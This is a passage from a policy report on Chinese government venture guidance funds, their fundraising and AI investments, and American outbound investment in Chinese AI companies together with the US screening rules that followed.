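Luong and colleagues ended their study with a table of signs by which readers could judge the funds in later years. These are the ones that later evidence bears on most directly:

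| Subject | Sign of improvement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fund size | Larger funds on average | Small, scattered funds |
| Outside investors | More investors without state ties, including foreign ones | State-owned companies still dominate |
| Fundraising | A smaller gap between targets and money raised | Funds routinely fall short |
| Investment | Less idle money, more for early-stage companies | Money sits idle or goes to established companies |
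| Decisions | Professional managers have more authority | Officials overrule them |
| Transparency | Funds publish more about their investments | Little information |

Wei and colleagues found little improvement in fundraising or investment by the end of 2021. Of 1,849 guidance funds in Zero2IPO's database, 26% had reached their fundraising target and 34% had made at least one investment. An executive told them that leading venture firms had little need for government money and disliked its conditions. Changes of leadership also left funds without a champion. Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, helped set up a fund for the data industry in 2016, hoping to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. The provincial leader behind the data strategy moved away the next year, and the database showed no investments by the fund as of 2021.

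These figures may overstate how many funds were idle, because Zero2IPO's records are incomplete. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) combined those records with a second investment database and with company registration records, which list shareholders. It identified 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in total capital and linked them to 45,419 companies. The registration records probably captured deals that Zero2IPO had missed, although a few large funds could account for much of the investment while many small ones made none.

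Beraja and colleagues also estimated that government funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, about 23% of the funds' investment. Their very broad definition of AI covered any company whose registered business description included terms such as "big data" or "automation", which gave 1.4 million AI firms in China. The industry ministry counted just over 6,600 in October 2026, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). Much of the $184 billion must therefore have gone to companies that few people would call AI companies.

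Beraja and colleagues' evidence on the choice of companies is more favourable to the funds. Before the investment, companies chosen by private investors had produced about three times as much AI software as those chosen by government funds. Afterwards, the government-backed companies grew faster, and their software output had risen about 500% by the end of 2023. But they had started from a lower base and still produced less in total than privately backed companies. Software output also doesn't measure profit, and the researchers say it remains unclear whether the funds' results justify their cost.

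They found signs that government money attracts private money, too. Among AI firms that received both, the government invested first in about 71% of cases. Private investors were also more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen a company directly than when the money came through a sub-fund. This suggests that investors saw the choice itself as useful information, perhaps about which companies officials would support. But these findings don't rule out the crowding-out that Xu described, because a private fund that never raised enough money to invest wouldn't appear in the data.

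The two studies also differ on where funds belong. Luong and colleagues count new funds in unsuitable regions as a sign of failure. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds were more common in poorer provinces than the number of AI firms there would predict, and argued that they might reach good companies that private investors overlook. Wei and colleagues' results give reason for caution, since funds in the wealthier east were more likely to meet their targets, and just over half of all funds with any investments were there.

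### New rules and new national funds

The State Council's rules of January 2025 address many of the problems described in CSET's study. Under the rules, governments should not set up several funds for the same industry or use funds to lure companies from elsewhere. The rules encourage lower local-investment quotas and call for evaluators to tolerate normal losses. They forbid officials to interfere in individual investment decisions, and forbid local governments to force state-owned companies to contribute.

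The rules show that the central government recognised these problems and thought they persisted. They call for Party leadership throughout the management of the funds, but also for officials to leave investment choices to professionals, so some of the tension between politics and profit remains.

Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost oversight of private investment funds* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the State Council had issued further guidelines, which include tighter supervision of government funds. Local governments were still competing for technology companies with generous funding and wasting public money, according to a CNBC analysis described in IANS's *China tightens oversight of over $3 trillion private fund sector* (2026). According to the same analysis, there were more than 2,100 guidance funds with a combined target of over 11 trillion yuan. That implies an average target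 of roughly 5 billion yuan, compared with 6.3 billion in early 2020. If the two counts are comparable, the average fund has shrunk, which is a bad sign according to CSET's table.

State money still dominates. Yue (2026) reports in *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem* that tougher regulation is pushing out weak private firms and leaving the market to well-funded state investors. A 22 billion yuan fund launched in Beijing in June 2026 was founded with money from nine city-owned companies and one city district, according to 投中网's *LP周报丨220亿，今年最大地方国资基金落子北京* (2026). Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* (November 2026) describes closer partnerships between multinational venture firms and local government funds, based on accounts from people in the industry rather than a count.

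The new National Venture Capital Guidance Fund is meant to get more money to young companies. The central government supplied 100 billion yuan and hopes to mobilise a total of 1 trillion. Its share would be 10%, well below the usual 20 to 30%, so the plan depends even more on other investors. The money passes through three regional funds, each with more than 50 billion yuan, and then a planned 600 or more sub-funds, according to 姚 (2026), in *一周产业基金｜京津冀基金与九只子基金达成合作意向，多地跨区域产业基金相继设立*. The fund for the Beijing region focuses on seed and start-up companies. This mandate matches one of CSET's signs of improvement, but earlier funds with similar mandates still invested in mature companies.

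China also has a 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) national fund for AI. According to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), an industry ministry official said in October 2026 that the fund had invested in a number of high-quality projects, but didn't name them or give the amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it has spent on AI or whether it backs young companies.

### Why the totals can't be added together

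Private-market totals for Chinese AI companies include money from government guidance funds, because "private-market" describes the companies that receive the money, not the investors. When a guidance fund buys shares in an AI startup, its money is part of the funding round that Crunchbase or another database records. Adding guidance-fund money to the private-market totals to estimate China's total AI investment would therefore count those purchases twice.

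The overlap between government funding and private-market investment totals could be very large. *Balancing Safety, Returns and Local Economic Benefits* (Yue, 2025) reports that government funds supply more than 80% of the money in China's primary market, where companies raise new capital. The share may be lower for leading AI companies, which also attract large technology firms and private venture funds. One of them, DeepSeek, raised nearly $16 billion in a single round from private and state-backed investors, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. By November 2026, registration records listed the private companies Tencent and Xiaohongshu and the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom among its investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. A private-market total would count the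 whole round, including the state-backed money.

Guidance-fund totals can also count the same money more than once. Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of government funds' investment went through other funds before reaching a company. In the city AI fund example, the startup's 100 million yuan is also part of the sub-fund's capital and of the 6 billion yuan that the city fund raised, so adding all three amounts would count it three times.

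An analyst also cannot simply subtract the overlap, because private-market totals exclude some guidance-fund money. The chip fund put 31.3 billion yuan into 19 publicly listed companies, and other funds have financed factories or made loans. The figures also cover different periods. The 4.76 trillion yuan is the total existing funds had raised by early 2020, whereas CSET's private-market figures count the deals announced in a single year.

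A combined figure would require tracing each investment to a company and checking whether a private-market database had already recorded it. Beraja and colleagues traced the investments, but their $184 billion can't be added to CSET's total for Chinese AI companies because the two figures overlap by an unknown amount and rest on different definitions of an AI company.

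## American investors in Chinese AI companies

American investors also join Chinese AI companies' funding rounds, and since 2021 CSET's researchers have advised the US government on whether to stop them. Arnold (2021) supported only a narrow form of outbound screening (government limits on domestic investors' deals abroad) in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. He told the commission, which advises Congress, that American capital was "not currently a limiting factor" in China's technology industry.

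Arnold drew part of his evidence from corporate venture capital, in which large companies buy stakes in startups. Foreign companies made 780 such investments in Chinese startups of all kinds between 2016 and 2020, and American companies made 256 of them. Companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong made over 5,000. The yearly number of American investments fell from 75 in 2018 to 43 in 2020. He also looked up the largest foreign shareholder in each of five prominent technology companies listed on mainland exchanges, and none held as much as 1%.

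He saw three problems with broad restrictions. Almost any Chinese technology firm has some tie to the state, so officials would struggle to separate dangerous companies from harmless ones. American investors would lose good returns and a way into Chinese markets. And investors from China or elsewhere would probably replace the American money.

Arnold wanted the government to restrict investment in companies that violate human rights, though he didn't expect this to slow China's technological progress. To restrict investment more broadly, officials would need to know what expertise the American investor in each deal had, whether it would share that expertise, and whether the Chinese company could get the same help elsewhere. As far as he knew, no office inside or outside government could provide this information. He thought recruiting more foreign talent would do more for American security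 than restricting investment.

### What CSET counted in 2023

CSET's *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (Weinstein and Luong, 2023) used Crunchbase data for 2015 to 2021. It found that 167 American investors had joined 401 of the 2,299 investment deals in Chinese AI companies, or 17%. Those deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, which was 37% of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised.

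The share of money is higher than the share of deals because Americans joined larger rounds. Dividing the money by the deals gives about $100 million for a round with an American investor and $37 million for one without, though both averages are too low because some deals have no published amount. Weinstein and Luong report that 91% of the American deals came at venture capital stages, "such as angel, seed, and pre-seed". Rounds that early rarely raise close to $100 million, so a small number of large, later rounds probably account for much of the $40.2 billion.

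CSET describes Chinese investors as dominant. Chinese investors alone accounted for 92% of the deals that no American joined and at least 71% of the money in them. That is about 1,750 deals, or three-quarters of all deals in Chinese AI companies, but only about $50 billion, or 45% of all the money. Chinese investors also put an unknown amount into the rounds that Americans joined, so their full share must be higher.

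*A call for overdue action to rein in outbound investment* (Awan, 2023) gave larger numbers for 2015 to 2023, with 243 American investors and 474 Chinese AI companies. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of an AI company, because two more years could hardly double the number of companies when American interest in China was falling.

### How $40.2 billion became American money

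The $40.2 billion is the full value of the rounds, and Weinstein and Luong say they don't know how much of it was American. Reuters included this caveat in its story of 1 February 2023, which the South China Morning Post carried, but FX Empire ran a copy under the headline *U.S. investors have plowed billions into China's AI sector, report shows*. The headline may well be true, but the report couldn't show that without knowing the American share.

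Other outlets left the caveat out. In a passage about American investors, the Daily Caller News Foundation wrote of $40.2 billion "flowing into" Chinese AI companies. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, a Nikkei Asia story, described Americans as "funneling" over $40 billion.

Chinese investment in American companies gives a rough idea of how much Americans actually contributed. Brown and Singh estimated that Chinese investors supplied 26–35% of the money in the American venture rounds they joined in 2015. If Americans supplied the same share of the Chinese rounds they joined, they contributed $10–14 billion, or around a tenth of what Chinese AI companies raised. The true figure could easily lie outside that range, since nobody has shown that American and Chinese investors take similar shares of a round.

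### Which investors are American

Winston & Strawn's *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of U.S. Venture Capital Firms* (2023) reproduces CSET's list of the ten most active American investors:

| Investor | Deals in Chinese AI companies | Share of the investor's AI deals that were in China |
|---|---|---|
| GGV Capital | 43 | 38% |
| SOSV | 38 | 13% |
| GSR Ventures | 33 | 53% |
| BlueRun Ventures | 20 | 83% |
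| DCM Ventures | 16 | 46% |
| Qualcomm Ventures | 13 | 21% |
| Walden International | 12 | 39% |
| Intel Capital | 11 | 8% |
| HAX | 11 | 13% |
| GL Ventures | 11 | 92% |

CSET updated the report on 16 February 2023 after Qualcomm supplied new information, but didn't specify in its note what changed. Reuters had reported 13 deals by Qualcomm Ventures two weeks earlier, and Winston & Strawn still listed 13 in a table in July, so the update probably didn't affect that count.

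The results depend heavily on which nationality each investor is assigned. AVCJ's *China VC and US regulation* explains that SOSV runs the HAX programme, so one American firm appears twice in the list. If the two entries don't overlap, SOSV joined 49 deals, more than GGV. Brown and Singh counted HAX as Chinese, so the same programme has been used as evidence of both Chinese investment in America and American investment in China.

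GGV has its headquarters in California, but it opened an office in China in 2005, and by 2014 about half its partners reportedly worked there. It also had associated funds that invested in renminbi. *The CCP's Investors* (2024), an investigation of American venture firms by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that some renminbi funds raise money from Americans and others don't. A database entry that names GGV therefore doesn't establish that American money was invested.

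Sequoia Capital China is missing from the list of top American investors, but the committee found that Americans were still its largest source of capital in 2023, when it separated from its Californian parent and became HongShan. If Weinstein and Luong treated it as Chinese, as Kagan and colleagues did, their count leaves out any round in which Sequoia China invested Americans' money and no other American firm took part.

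### The argument for restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that American investors bring contacts, reputation and know-how that help Chinese AI companies, including some that serve the Chinese military, and that Washington can cut off this help by restricting the investment. Their argument doesn't require the American contribution to be large.

Individual cases support the claim about know-how. Qualcomm Ventures gave the Chinese company ZongMu access to Qualcomm's Snapdragon processors, and Weinstein and Luong judged that ZongMu would have had more trouble filling this gap without American help, according to The Wire China's *Who Is Qualcomm Ventures* (2023). In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Luong (2024) says that Intel Capital's investment raised the profile of the AI chip company Easy Tech, after which a state-backed fund from Zhuhai also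 invested. The select committee adds that Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on the board of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, from 2001 to 2018.

Qualcomm can supply processors to a company without owning any of it, which weakens the ZongMu case. As with Alibaba and Quixey, the commercial relationship mattered at least as much as the shareholding. A government worried about the processors would do better to control their export than to restrict investment.

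It is much less certain that American help makes a difference to Chinese AI as a whole. Venture investors look for companies that already seem promising, so a company's later success doesn't show that its American backers caused it. Weinstein and Luong themselves doubted that screening would have a "long-term crippling effect" on Chinese AI. Arnold thought Chinese AI firms were becoming less reliant on foreign money and expertise, and in facial recognition they were already at or near the cutting edge.

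American investment was also falling before Washington restricted it. PitchBook's *Examining US Investments in China* (2023) counted 107 commitments by American limited partners to venture funds for China in 2018 and 31 in 2022. Supporters of restriction can reply that totals are the wrong measure. In the KrASIA story, Weinstein stressed that the companies were far from a stock market listing, and a well-known backer helps most at that stage because it attracts other investors.

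The number of American-backed companies that serve the military depends heavily on the definition. CSET found only one that developed AI for military or public safety uses, according to a summary of the Reuters story. The select committee examined just five venture firms and found that they had invested more than $1.9 billion in AI companies it linked to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses.

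These findings are compatible, because CSET sorted companies by the main use of their AI, while the committee also counted companies' customers, research partners and joint laboratories. Over $1 billion of the committee's total was Sequoia's investment in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which the committee included mainly because of censorship and surveillance. About $350 million went to companies that the committee tied to the military, including two space companies. The committee's figures have one great advantage over CSET's, because they come from the venture firms' own records and measure what the firms actually paid. However, GSR Ventures, for one, withheld exact amounts for some companies, citing Chinese data rules.

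The AI company 4Paradigm is one of the clearest military cases. Sequoia China began investing in it in March 2015 and put in about $81 million. In 2020 the Chinese military gave 4Paradigm a contract for decision-making software, and in 2023 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. A ban on investing in companies on the Entity List would have taken effect eight years after Sequoia China's first investment, while a broader ban covering any company that might one day sell to the military would include most of Chinese AI, which is the problem Arnold had described.

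Even a well-targeted rule on American investment would have to account for investors from other countries. Two-thirds of the foreign corporate investments that Arnold counted came from outside the United States, with Singapore, Taiwan and Japan the largest sources after it. European investors matter less, as they took part in only 3.7% of investments in Chinese AI between 2017 and 2022, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

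Those investors can replace American money more easily than they can replace an American firm's reputation or engineering knowledge. Arnold accepted this, and expected restrictions to be useful mainly where they also stopped the transfer of talent and expertise. This suggests a rule aimed more at investors who take board seats and advise companies than at passive money. But expertise can stay when the American owner leaves. Sequoia's Chinese business, for example, became HongShan under the same leader, Neil Shen. The committee expected such splits to reduce the flow of American expertise, but warned that they might also shield some American capital from the new rules.

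### From the executive order to the 2025 act

On 9 August 2023, President Biden ordered restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. The Treasury then asked for comments on a first outline of the rules. For military, intelligence and surveillance uses, the outline banned investment only in companies whose AI was designed to be "exclusively used" for those purposes.

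Weinstein, Luong and three co-authors from CSET, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Atlantic Council objected to that wording in a September 2023 comment. They proposed covering AI "intended, entirely or in part," for such uses. Most AI systems can serve both civilian and military customers, so a company could avoid the original ban by having a single civilian product line. Luong pointed out in her testimony the following February that 4Paradigm would have avoided it.

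Luong went further and recommended a list of companies in which Americans may not invest. Officials wouldn't have to decide which software counts as military, and all investors would use the same list. Without one, a firm might study a deal carefully and turn it down, only for a less careful competitor to take it. She also argued that the United States would be less effective acting alone than with its allies.

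The select committee published its report the same month. It recommended banning investment in companies on many existing government blacklists. It also recommended restricting investment in whole sectors, because some companies start working with the military only after they have grown. A blacklist-based ban could have stopped one investment described in the report, the $35 million that Walden put into the chip company SJSemi in October 2021, about a year after SJSemi was added to the Entity List. Such a ban would not have stopped GSR Ventures from investing in a third company alongside the blacklisted speech recognition firm iFlytek, a case Reuters took from CSET's report.

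The Treasury's final rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some investments and requires investors to notify the government of others. The rule still uses the word "exclusively", but the ban now also covers AI that the Chinese developer intends for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, as well as the most computationally demanding models, whatever their purpose.

Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The law extends the rules, which already covered China, Hong Kong and Macau, to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro regime, and adds technologies such as hypersonic systems, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. It also sets up a process for finding deals that investors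 failed to report.

Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) reports that the act provides $150 million for the work and calls for a public database of companies covered by the rules, an idea the Treasury had considered and rejected. For comparison, CFIUS, which screens inbound investment, had about $45 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025).

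According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the existing rule applies until it does. In *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), Skadden doesn't expect the changes to have much effect on how much Americans invest abroad. That would fit the fact that American investment had already declined before the rules existed.

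### CSET's proposals and the final texts

Much of what CSET's researchers asked for appears in the rules in some form:

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Collect data on American investment in China through a pilot programme (2023) | Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals |
| Bar investment in companies on the Entity List (2023) | The rule does so only if the company also works on a covered technology |
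| Cover AI intended even partly for military use (2023) | The rule adds an intention test but keeps "exclusively" |
| Publish a list of barred companies (2024) | The 2025 act calls for a public database and permits sanctions |
| Coordinate with allies (2021 and 2024) | The 2025 act requires the Treasury to engage with other governments |

The database is only part of what Luong wanted. It would help investors identify companies that the technology rules already cover, whereas her list would have barred investment in a company because of what it is and whom it works for. The act's optional sanctions are closer to her proposal, because the president may apply them to companies that are on certain government blacklists or have significant operations in Chinese defence or surveillance. They also resemble CSET's 2023 proposal to widen an existing Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies.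 HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) confirms that the act requires engagement with other governments, but the act can't make them adopt similar rules.

CSET's influence on these texts is hard to establish. The Biden administration was already preparing its order when the 2023 report appeared, so the report can't have prompted it. Weinstein and Luong had also urged officials to fully understand American support for Chinese AI before acting, and the order came six months later. The joint comment is more likely to have had an influence, since the Treasury changed the passage it criticised in the direction it proposed. But the Treasury had invited public comments, and others could have raised the same obvious objection. The select committee also wanted Congress to use lists of companies.

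The report's effect on the congressional investigation is much clearer. In July 2023 the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to GGV, GSR, Qualcomm Ventures and Walden, all among the ten investors CSET ranked most active. *US House panel scrutinises four venture capital firms* reports that the committee said "publicly available investment data" led it to the four, and that each letter referred to CSET's research. GGV announced the separation of its Chinese business two months later. The committee noted the timing, although GGV said it had been changing its approach to China since 2018.
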